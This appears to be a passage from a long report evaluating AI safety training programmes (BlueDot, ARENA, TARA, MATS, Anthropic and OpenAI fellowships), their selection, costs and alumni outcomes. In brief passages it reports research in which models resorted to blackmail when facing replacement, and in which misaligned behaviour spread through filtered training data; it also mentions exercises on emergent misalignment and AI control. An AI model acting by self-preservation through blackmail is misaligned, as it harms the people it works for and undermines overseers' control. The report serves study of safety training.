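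BlueDot is in a better position, because it has trained thousands of people and rejects more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy. But rejected applicants can still read the course materials for free, and may get in next time. The comparison would therefore mostly measure what the discussions, the facilitator and BlueDot's introductions to employers add to the reading. That would still be worth knowing, because applicants are competing for those additions.

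### What the certificate is evidence of

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* says that people who complete the course receive a digital certificate to show on LinkedIn or to employers. BlueDot describes the certificates for its courses as certificates of completion, and it decides who has completed a course. BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, an older set of rules, told participants to attend every discussion. Those who didn't could receive a written warning and, very rarely, be removed. The list of units for Technical AI Safety includes no exam.

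The admission process may matter more to an employer than the 30 hours. Anyone can run a group using BlueDot's curriculum, but BlueDot Impact (2026) gives certificates only to members of official groups, who have all passed its application process. Someone who did the same reading and had equally good discussions in an unofficial group would not get one.

BlueDot gives limited weight to finishing its own courses. It treats AGI Strategy as "a prerequisite and not as a ticket" for its governance course, and may reject graduates whose only next step is to take another course. Its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. Employers looking to recruit have also asked who was taking the course. This suggests that employers value BlueDot as a place to find people. It is much weaker evidence for the opinion in the *Roadmap* guide that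 the certificate itself helps. A recommendation from a facilitator who has listened to a participant's arguments for twelve hours probably counts for more than the certificate.

Other courses have somewhat different requirements. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes a textbook and offers joint certificates to groups that teach from it. According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, providers commonly require participants to attend 80% of sessions (which allows one absence in an eight-week course), read the textbook, participate actively and submit a final project or equivalent. The project makes the certificate a stronger signal than attendance alone, but requirements vary by provider, so an employer would have to ask which group issued the certificate and who looked at the project. AI Safety Collab (2025), a network of local groups whose technical track uses the textbook, reported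 that 63% of participants had completed earlier rounds.

The Center for AI Safety, a separate American organisation, covers different material in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a non-technical introduction to how AI works, why experts worry about it and how society might manage the risks. Finishing it is not evidence of technical skill. BlueDot refers people who want a credential for corporate compliance work to professional certification bodies.

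### Marked work

A university course can be a stronger credential, because teachers normally mark work that counts towards a degree, and some students get low marks. CeSIA's textbook is also the basis of a master's course at ENS Paris-Saclay, with seven two-hour sessions and a project. Its 14 hours of class are only slightly more than BlueDot's 12 hours of discussion, so its advantage as a credential comes from the marking.

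*AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), a teacher's introduction to a university course, contains questions whose answers would give a marker a lot to assess. One is which safety methods improve as models become more capable and which get worse. An answer that explains why human feedback becomes less reliable, and considers whether other models could help people give it, would be better than one that only lists methods. Another is whether bad behaviour can always be traced to the training data or the objective. Two students with perfect attendance could write very different answers to either question, and a certificate of completion wouldn't show the difference.

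BlueDot's judges scored projects on a rubric in 2024, so it had most of what it needed to grade work. It could print that score on the certificate. Employers would then need to know how often two judges agree about the same project, which Jones doesn't report.

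## ARENA's five-week technical course

A graduate of BlueDot's course can explain why researchers look inside language models, but may never have written code to do it. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches people to write that code. Its full-time courses take about 30 people and are held at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by several safety programmes. ARENA explained after its second course that the syllabus grew out of Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and a bootcamp at Redwood Research.

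### The syllabus

The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks and PyTorch, a software library for building them. Participants work with networks that recognise images and study backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each of a network's internal numbers would affect its error.

The second week covers transformers and interpretability. Participants build a transformer and then reproduce results from well-known papers. One result is about induction heads, components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Participants also practise using linear probes and sparse autoencoders, two of the four techniques on Nanda's list.

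The third week is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Participants train agents in small simulated environments, using methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. They then carry out the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is applying PPO to a language model.

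In the fourth week, participants decide which potential harm to test for, use a language model to write test questions, and build agents that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. They run the tests in Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They spend the last week on a project, careers talks and conversations with former participants.

A taught day starts with a lecture, and participants spend most of the rest pair programming. Two people work on the same exercise, usually with one typing while the other reads along and looks for mistakes, and they swap regularly. If they get stuck, they can ask a teaching assistant for help through a chat channel. Participants describe how the pairing went on a two-minute daily form, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose future partners. Many people on the summer 2026 course thought pair programming was the most valuable way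 to learn the material, though ARENA found that it divided opinion more than any other part of the programme. It also makes individual skill harder to judge, since one partner may have done most of a finished exercise.

### Building a small transformer

One day's exercise is to build GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from basic parts. GPT-2 predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The cat sat on the", it should give a fairly high probability to words such as "mat". The smallest version works like this:

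1. A lookup table turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, and a second table adds information about its position.
2. An attention head calculates three shorter lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key to compare with other tokens' queries, and a value, which holds the information to pass on.
3. The head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one's query by the other's key, number by number, adding up the results and dividing by the square root of the list's length. A mask removes every score that links a token to a later one, so that the model can't read the word it has to predict.
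4. The head turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.
5. A small network then processes each token separately. It expands the token's list to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the list again.
6. The model adds the results of steps 4 and 5 to the token's existing numbers. It has 12 blocks like this in a row, with 12 attention heads in each.
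7. A final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Learners usually get an outline of the code and fill in the important lines. For example, step 5 of *Implementing self-attention*, a Calvin University notebook for students, leaves the layer sizes blank.

Step 4 is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a head is processing "sat", and its scores for "The", "cat" and "sat" are 0, 2 and 1. The weight on "cat" is

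e² / (e⁰ + e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67,

and the other two words get 0.09 and 0.24. The head therefore passes on mostly what the model has stored at "cat".

Much of the learning comes from bugs. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly should start with an error of about 10.8 (ln 50,257). A much higher number suggests a mistake in the code. If the learner forgets the mask, the model can see the next token during training, and the error falls almost to zero. The model then writes nonsense when it generates text, because there is no next token to copy. Someone who has made this mistake may be quicker to distrust a surprisingly good result in their own research.

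The exercise also prepares people for interpretability. A learner who has written step 2 knows where to find the value for "cat" and can try activation patching, which here means overwriting that value with the one from a sentence about a dog to see whether the prediction changes. But somebody else chose the problem, divided it into steps and knew the answer, so doing the exercise well doesn't show that a person can choose a question or design an experiment.

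### The 2026 additions

ARENA completed its largest expansion just after the January 2026 course. It reported that its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two. ARENA borrowed the chapter's framing from Anthropic, and several of the exercises reproduce recent research.

One set is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Participants learn to fine-tune such models and write automatic graders for their answers. In another set, they look for the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect its final answer, including in a scenario about blackmail. In a third, they find directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and limit how far the model drifts from its usual role as an assistant.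 They can also build a small version of Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model questions another to look for bad behaviour.

ARENA also expanded its older chapters. The interpretability material now includes attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence one another and its output. Participants can also train language models using rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and do new exercises on AI control.

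ARENA's main reason is that methods in the field can become obsolete within months. It wants to keep teaching the skills most in demand, and participants and outsiders had suggested some of the topics. But the course is still five weeks long. Several people on the summer course said that they and others got only about halfway through the interpretability material, and one asked whether interpretability should get less time now that the industry's priorities are changing. Working with AI coding agents was among the most frequent requests for future courses. Adding it would mean cutting something else or letting people skip more exercises.

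### The eighth course

The eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the one before. ARENA selected people by application, coding test and interview. It looked for skill in Python and for signs that applicants would work on safety rather than on AI development in general. It doesn't report whether scores on the coding test predict later research. It gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but 35 fits better because eight of the people selected could not come and 27 started. One left partway through. Twelve of the 26 who finished had doctorates or were working towards them, and eight already had experience in AI safety.

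Before the course and on its last day, participants rated their own skill, from 1 for a complete beginner to 10 for a complete expert. They also guessed how long the same material would have taken them alone. The averages for the last three courses are similar:

| Course began | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 |
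| January 2026 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 |
| May 2026 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 |

Ratings for particular tasks mostly rose further. In the summer course, confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Participants had just spent a week on reinforcement learning, so some of this increase surely reflects real learning. But ARENA sets no final test, so nobody knows how many of them could build the agent without a partner or a teaching assistant. It also has no comparison group to show what similar people would have learned elsewhere in the same five weeks.

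Participants' self-rated skill in evaluations rose by 3.6 points, more than in either of the other two subjects. Yet they thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, only slightly longer than the week they spent on it. By their estimates, the course saved them less time in evaluations than in the other two subjects.

The 9.6-week figure is the sum of participants' guesses for the four taught weeks (2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3), so it should be compared with four weeks rather than five. By that comparison, the course would more than halve the time. The guesses assume that people would have kept going, but one participant doubted this and wrote that ARENA's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen" rather than speed. ARENA agrees that this is a large part of what it offers. When it asked all 26 participants for the most valuable thing they had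 gained, though, 18 mentioned machine learning skills and 12 mentioned personal connections.

### ARENA's reply on self-assessment

Some participants in the September 2025 course said their first ratings had been too generous because they hadn't known how much there was to learn. If so, the figures understate their progress. ARENA said this problem is difficult to solve robustly and referred readers to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at something tend to overrate themselves.

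From January 2026, ARENA asked participants on the last day how accurate their first self-ratings had been. In January, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In the summer, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and only two said too high. If they were right, the summer gains are somewhat exaggerated, because more participants had underrated themselves at the start than had overrated themselves.

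ARENA's problem is that the same person may mean something different by "6 out of 10" after five weeks of study. The Dunning-Kruger effect doesn't fit this problem very well because it concerns differences between people, and a researcher writing in Fortune (2023) argues that the usual mathematical method for showing it may be wrong. Differences between people do matter when self-ratings are used to judge competence. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes medical trainees on an obstetrics placement who were getting Ds and Fs in the exam but thought they were getting a B or B minus, while the best trainees slightly underrated themselves. Self-ratings are therefore least useful for finding the people who most need more training.

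ARENA could avoid most of this with a short practical test. On the first day, each person would work alone for an hour to find a few bugs planted in a small transformer. On the last day, they would repeat the test with a different transformer.

ARENA could also create a comparison group without turning anyone away. It could admit enough people for two courses at once, randomly choose who goes first, and give everyone the test at the end of the first course. With 26 people in each group, ARENA would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average graduate ahead of roughly four-fifths of those still waiting. Five weeks of full-time study should raise scores on this kind of test by at least that much.

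### Jobs after ARENA

Six of the 26 finishers had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, as ARENA acknowledges, so the course can't have led to them. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because of the course. ARENA describes these two as "counterfactual placements", which seems premature because neither person had got the job yet. Eight more were applying for jobs and five planned to apply. The remaining finisher planned to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap.

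ARENA's surveys end on the last day of the course, and it has published no systematic follow-up of its alumni. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 profiles of people from nine more advanced fellowships, seven of whom had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. The true number is probably higher, because ARENA wasn't one of the nine and people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. The dataset can't show what share of ARENA's alumni reach a fellowship, because it starts with people who got into one.

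### TARA, the Saturday version

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches ARENA's materials to people who can't leave a job or family for five weeks. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on 14 Saturdays, pair programmed with a different partner each week and could get help from a remote teaching assistant. They covered about one ARENA day each Saturday. At that pace the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning and used the last three weeks for projects. Some participants felt that rotating partners held them back when their skill levels didn't match.

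TARA was much less selective than ARENA. It admitted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished, which meant attending at least ten Saturdays and completing a project. Each person paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back on finishing. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, the 19 put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average. These are guesses by people who had just finished a course they liked, but they support the view that structure and motivation matter a great deal. The estimate of 9.6 weeks for studying alone means little for people who would have quit partway through.

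TARA's first course cost A$899 a person, or about £430. ARENA's costs are harder to work out. ARENA has said that it pays for travel and accommodation but not stipends, which keeps the cost of an extra participant fairly low. A commenter matched one 33-person course to a grant of £245,895, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024). If that grant covered the whole course and nothing else, the course cost about £7,450 a person, or about 17 times as much as TARA. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a later grant of £817,200, but the cost per person can't be calculated because the number of courses it covered hasn't been published.

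The real cost gap is smaller, because TARA's organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants. TARA later corrected its report to say so, and one of its authors now suggests that the format is 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships. ARENA's participants also spend five uninterrupted weeks in an office with working researchers, and they rated being there 9.4 out of 10.

One advantage of TARA as evidence is that it set targets in advance. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 other programmes and found that none had chosen its outcome measures before a course ran. In its Manifund funding application, *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, TARA set targets of at least 80% completing the course and more than half moving into AI safety roles within 12 months. It met the first target, with 19 of 21 participants (90%) finishing.

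It is less clear whether TARA met the second target, which counted only AI safety roles. A year later, TARA (2026) reported that 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked (60%) had secured either a fellowship or an AI safety role. The share of all 21 starters could be anywhere from 43%, if none of the other six succeeded, to 71%, if they all did. No one knows how many of the nine would have secured these positions without TARA. Still, this is a longer follow-up than ARENA has published, and TARA has spent far less.

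TARA has since grown. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* put the first round of 2026 at about 75 people in six cities. TARA needs more teachers, and its *One week left* (2026) asks that applicants have strong machine learning skills and have completed most or all of ARENA's curriculum. Completing the curriculum has thus become a kind of qualification. But ARENA publishes the exercises online and sets no exam, so TARA still has to assess how well each applicant learned them.

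## Mentored research fellowships: MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI

Mentored fellowships start with a question that nobody has answered, whereas ARENA exercises have known answers. The best documented fellowship is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the program has had 631 participants since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started their own fellowships and may hire the fellows they train.

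### Twelve weeks at MATS

The next MATS programme runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London, and most fellows work 40 hours a week. Applicants first choose from seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who advance then apply to streams, small groups led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer, which may not be from their first choice. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to doctoral supervisors.

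Fellows spend much of the first few weeks working out a project with their mentor and learning how the mentor likes to work, and they often rethink their first idea. About halfway through the fellowship, they submit a research plan. At the end, they present a poster at a symposium for people in the field.

A mentor meets a fellow for at least an hour a week and answers messages between meetings. This guarantees about 12 hours of meetings in 480 hours of work. Research managers, who are MATS staff, supplement this mentoring. They meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress, comment on research plans, and help with stalled projects, grant applications, conference submissions and career decisions.

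MATS does little formal teaching beyond workshops on parts of the research process and seminars on technical safety and governance. *Applying to MATS* warns that the programme may not suit people who want a structured curriculum, an academic credential or tasks with well-defined answers. The ideal applicant knows about as much as a graduate of BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course and has usually done research at postgraduate level.

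Fellows learn the rest by doing the project. MATS lists inoculation prompting among the lines of research its fellows have helped to develop. In their experiments on it, Wichers and colleagues had to decide how many training runs were enough and which irrelevant instructions to test. Fellows can learn in a seminar why controls matter, but they have to work out which controls a new experiment needs, and a mentor can point out the ones they missed. One former fellow said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another described getting a picture of the field by osmosis, from seminars, other fellows and people at parties.

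After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six or twelve months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess the work they submitted during the programme without knowing whose it is. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted about 80% of extension applicants. About three-quarters of all fellows continue, so for most of them MATS is more like a year in a junior research job than a summer school. The extension makes up roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend at MATS.

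The blind review is unusual among alignment programmes because people other than the mentor help judge the quality of the work. But four in five applicants for an extension succeed, so getting one doesn't distinguish a fellow much from the others. Employers would learn more if MATS reported how often the reviewers and the mentor disagreed.

### Choosing the mentors

MATS largely decides what it teaches when it chooses mentors, because a fellow who joins an interpretability researcher learns interpretability. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS had planned for about 80. MATS asked 12 advisers from non-profit research groups, policy institutes, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies to help it choose mentors.

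Each adviser rated the prospective mentors whose work they knew best on a scale of 1 to 10 and suggested how many fellows each should have. Every applicant received ratings from at least three advisers, except one who had applied late. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, then picked some with averages between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. When deciding how many fellows to give returning mentors, it also considered ratings from earlier fellows and research managers. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which its staff choose the advisers, the advisers choose the mentors, the mentors choose the fellows, and the fellows often choose the projects.

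| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

MATS accepted 61% of the applicants who worked on oversight and control but only 29% of those who worked on interpretability. The interpretability mentors took more fellows each, which made up some of the difference. Even so, the share of fellows working on interpretability fell from 44% to 23% in a year, a change that would have required a new syllabus in a university department.

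Half of the advisers worked on some form of interpretability, so they had expertise in the subject. They may have found these applicants weaker, or thought the field already had enough people studying interpretability. A single overall rating can't separate those two judgements. It would help to ask advisers for separate scores for how well the person is likely to mentor and how much the research matters.

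Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, which is close to Wentworth's own research. MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings when it chose mentors for neglected areas. This keeps specialists in a small area from being outvoted, but one or two people's opinions can then determine whether any newcomers learn that area.

One reader of MATS's account objected that a breakdown of the advisers by employer and research area gave outsiders almost no basis for deciding whether to trust them, and asked for names. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in journal peer review. The reader answered that most peer review has historically not been anonymous, and that the anonymous kind does not have a great track record. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, including Neel Nanda; the other two had asked not to be named. Applicants can see from the names whose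 research taste shaped the list of mentors, though the ratings remain private.

Other fellowships also publish lists of projects. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* used these lists to study where the field is training its next researchers. Garg had spent several months applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success. Garg counted projects and mentor streams at MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, each labelled by research theme. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a full-time fellowship in which most people write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time and remote, so people can take part while working or finishing a degree.

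Garg treats each listed project as a bet on what newcomers should work on. This is sensible, because a mentor who offers a project commits time to supervising it, which is stronger evidence than an opinion about what the field needs. But counting listings gives a project with one fellow the same weight as a stream with five. In MATS's winter 2024–25 programme, governance had 16% of the mentors but only 10% of the fellows. Counting fellows would better show what the next researchers are learning.

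All four programmes mainly produce research. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that nearly all entry programmes in the field prepare people for research, even though research is not the most neglected career in AI safety. In autumn 2026, when it began running three programmes a year, MATS partly addressed this criticism by adding a track for people who want to start organisations or training programmes.

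### Where the alumni work

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research.

There were about 157 alumni in all (72 ÷ 0.46), of whom about 56 said they worked on alignment and 85 didn't reply to the survey. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 85 did, to about 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to work on alignment as those who did, the true share was about 57%. People who have left a field generally have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

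"Conducting alignment research independently" could describe someone with a year's grant or someone between jobs. One of the alumni called independent research gruelling and lonely. Counting only jobs and internships, the share could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

It also isn't always obvious which jobs should count as successes. Only one respondent in the main results reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS later listed three such alumni, two of whom first replied after it had finished the analysis. Two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. If MATS had only asked whether alumni worked at a company with a safety team, it would have counted both as successes.

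MATS's more recent figures cover a wider field that includes security. In January 2026, MATS claimed that about 80% of its alumni work in that field. In an announcement for its autumn programme, it applied the 80% only to those who had graduated before 2025. By November, MATS was reporting that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field.

The drop from 80% to 75% may come mostly from adding the people who graduated in 2025. If they made up a third of the larger group, and 80% of the earlier graduates were still in the field, the share among the 2025 graduates would be 65%. Many of them may have needed more time to find a job. Some earlier graduates may also have left the field, or MATS's newer fellows may be finding it harder to get hired. Separate figures for each year would distinguish these explanations.

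*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists a related question that its dataset could help answer: how many fellows still work in AI safety one, two and three years later. MATS could track each cohort this way and look up the careers of people who don't answer its surveys, as BlueDot did for its 2022 participants.

### What alumni say they gained

MATS also asked the 2024 respondents how it had helped them in job applications. Increased research or technical skill was the most common benefit (49%), ahead of career capital that employers could easily recognise (38%). 8% said MATS hadn't helped.

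MATS's 2025 survey gave a similar order. Among the 123 respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but the written summary in *Where do MATS alumni go?* concludes that alumni name skill less often than networking and credentials. This is true only if the other three answers are combined, for 75 mentions.

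The distinction affects how much MATS adds to the field. If fellows become better researchers, the field gains whatever extra work they can now do. A stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets a job, which benefits the fellow but not the field. A mentor's reference can benefit the field, because it gives employers information they couldn't get from a short interview and may help them hire the better applicant.

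Other fellows seem to matter at least as much as mentors. In 2024, 82% of alumni said their peers had provided a significant share or the largest share of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Nearly two-thirds had met a research collaborator. The least helpful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience. A programme that grew by giving each mentor more fellows could therefore lose some of what makes it useful.

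Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let several of Apollo's founders see each other's work before committing. MATS chose to publish this testimonial, so it isn't typical, but it describes a specific benefit that would be hard to get from a remote course.

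The evidence on publications is weaker. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, a discussion site. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but MATS didn't report the two answers separately, and "possibly" is a weaker claim. Only 8% thought the programme had made the publication much better.

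A few alumni described drawbacks. One would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and a machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said that writing the research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a lot of time away from research. One found the experience slightly negative overall and left feeling they had no place in the field. Placement figures don't include these drawbacks, which anyone deciding whether to apply would want to know about.

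### What a fellowship costs

Each MATS fellow in winter 2027 will get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, a total of $43,200 for 12 weeks, not counting housing, meals, travel, staff and any extension. A hundred fellows would cost at least $4.3 million, slightly more than the invented programme that spent $4 million to train 100 people. If 75 of them ended up in the field, each of those 75 would have cost $57,600. If only 20 of the 100 were in the field because of MATS, as in the invented example, each added researcher would have cost $216,000. The figure of 20 is a guess, and it affects the result more than anything in MATS's budget.

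MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 because alumni said they would have come for less. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come for nothing. The winter 2027 stipend works out to $40 an hour again. Higher pay may be worth the money if it brings in people with children or student debt, whom surveys of attendees are likely to miss.

Pivotal offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 towards accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. Its total per fellow for nine weeks is less than half the MATS figure for twelve weeks, even with MATS housing left out. About 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows have continued on funded extensions, close to the share at MATS. The similar shares don't show that the two programmes produce equally good researchers, because each programme decides who gets its extensions.

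SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't have to house participants, so they can spend much less on each one. Whether they are better value depends on how many researchers they add to the field. A remote programme that spent a hypothetical $4,000 per participant would match a cost of $216,000 per added researcher if just one participant in 54 entered the field because of it. MATS would need one in five to match the same figure. An effect of one in 54 would be nearly impossible to detect by comparing participants with rejected applicants, because normal variation between the two groups would hide it.

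Adding up the results of different programmes can also count the same person more than once. MATS recommends SPAR and ARENA to people who want to improve their chances of admission. A researcher who did all three could appear in three sets of alumni statistics, and three funders could each attribute that researcher's career to their own funding.

### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic planned its first fellowship for 10 to 15 people, who would start in March 2025 and work full time for six months. It wanted each of them to produce a research paper as first or joint first author. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over the four months, two and a half times as much as at MATS.

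Fellows' work is already used to train other researchers. ARENA's new material uses Petri and attribution graphs, and Anthropic credits its fellows with work on both. Another group of fellows studied subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no obvious connection to owls. This worked only when both models started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers carefully filtered the data.

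Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. According to an earlier announcement, over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined Anthropic.

Some of the difference is probably due to how long fellows have had to publish. A fellow who finished last month may have a paper on the way, while everyone in the first cohort has had more than a year. In MATS's 2025 survey, between 64% and 100% of respondents in each of the seven earlier groups had published something since MATS, compared with 40% and 33% in the two most recent groups.

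The fellowship has also changed since the first cohort. Fellows have a third less time, and Anthropic has had to find many more mentors and projects. It may have accepted some weaker applicants to fill the extra places, although a better-known programme also attracts more strong ones. The number of fellows it can hire depends on its vacancies as well as on the fellows' ability.

Chance may also have played a part. In a cohort of 15, the gap between 80% and 65% is about two people, and the gap between 40% and 35% is less than one, so the hiring figures are very weak evidence that anything has got worse. Anthropic could settle the question about publications by reporting how many fellows in each cohort had published a year after finishing.

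According to cleverhack, Anthropic also has a new Anthropic Residency, which pays people who already lead technical work to do research for six weeks to six months.

### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI's first safety fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or in a Berkeley office run by Constellation, an AI safety research centre. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems, so they can test how a released model behaves but would struggle to study how OpenAI trained it.

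Both companies say they value research ability above credentials. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, and says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgement and execution ahead of "specific credentials", though it asks for references. These policies probably help people with unusual backgrounds. But applicants still have to show that they can do research, and the easiest way is to point to research they have done, often under a mentor at another fellowship. A fellowship can therefore become a credential even when nobody intends it to, which is roughly what the 30 MATS alumni who mentioned their CVs described.

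### An employer as teacher, judge and recruiter

A company has good reasons to train people it might hire. Over four months of joint work, it learns far more about how someone designs experiments and reacts when those experiments fail than it would from an interview. It also has an incentive to judge fellows accurately, because it will work with the ones it hires. Fellows learn what the job is like before taking it, and they have access to researchers and computing budgets that few universities could offer.

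A company's rate of hiring its own fellows is poor evidence of how well it teaches them. Anthropic hired over 35% of its fellows, but it had also selected them, trained them and judged their work. Job offers from other employers would be more independent evidence, as would blind reviews of the fellows' final work by outsiders.

MATS separates these roles better, though not completely. It points out that it is a non-profit with no financial stake in the AI industry. Still, many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and all three have hired its alumni. A fellow whose mentor works at one of these companies may be spending twelve weeks with a future employer, much as an Anthropic fellow might.

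A more serious worry is that fellows who want a job may avoid research that could embarrass the company. Anthropic's fellows work on projects that its staff propose, on questions the company considers important. They have so far been able to publish some unflattering results. In one project, fellows placed 16 leading models, including Anthropic's, in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. But a company can more easily publish a result like this, which also applies to its competitors, than a study arguing that it released a particular model too soon.

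OpenAI's fellowship attracted suspicion from the first day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company announced it hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a fellowship with mentors, funding and an outside host takes a while to arrange. The programme could still be useful to its participants, but it couldn't replace a permanent safety team because fellows leave after five months and never see the company's internal systems.

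Company fellowships may also affect where the field's researchers end up. Governments and independent evaluators need some of the same people to check the companies' work, but they don't get four months to observe each candidate before hiring. When a former Anthropic fellow applies to them, they also have to work out why the fellow is looking elsewhere. The fellow might have turned down an offer, gone back to finish a doctorate, or wanted to stay and been rejected. An employer who assumes that Anthropic kept all the best people will underrate those who chose to leave. The fellow's mentor could correct that impression with an honest reference, but the mentor's company may be competing to hire the same person.

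## MATS's data on whether applications predict research performance

MATS rejects about 95% of applicants, so its value to the field depends partly on whether it accepts the right people. The most detailed evidence is MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses of the programme's records, dated 10 May 2026. The analyses compare people's applications with whether mentors chose them, how mentors rated them during the fellowship, and whether they later published.

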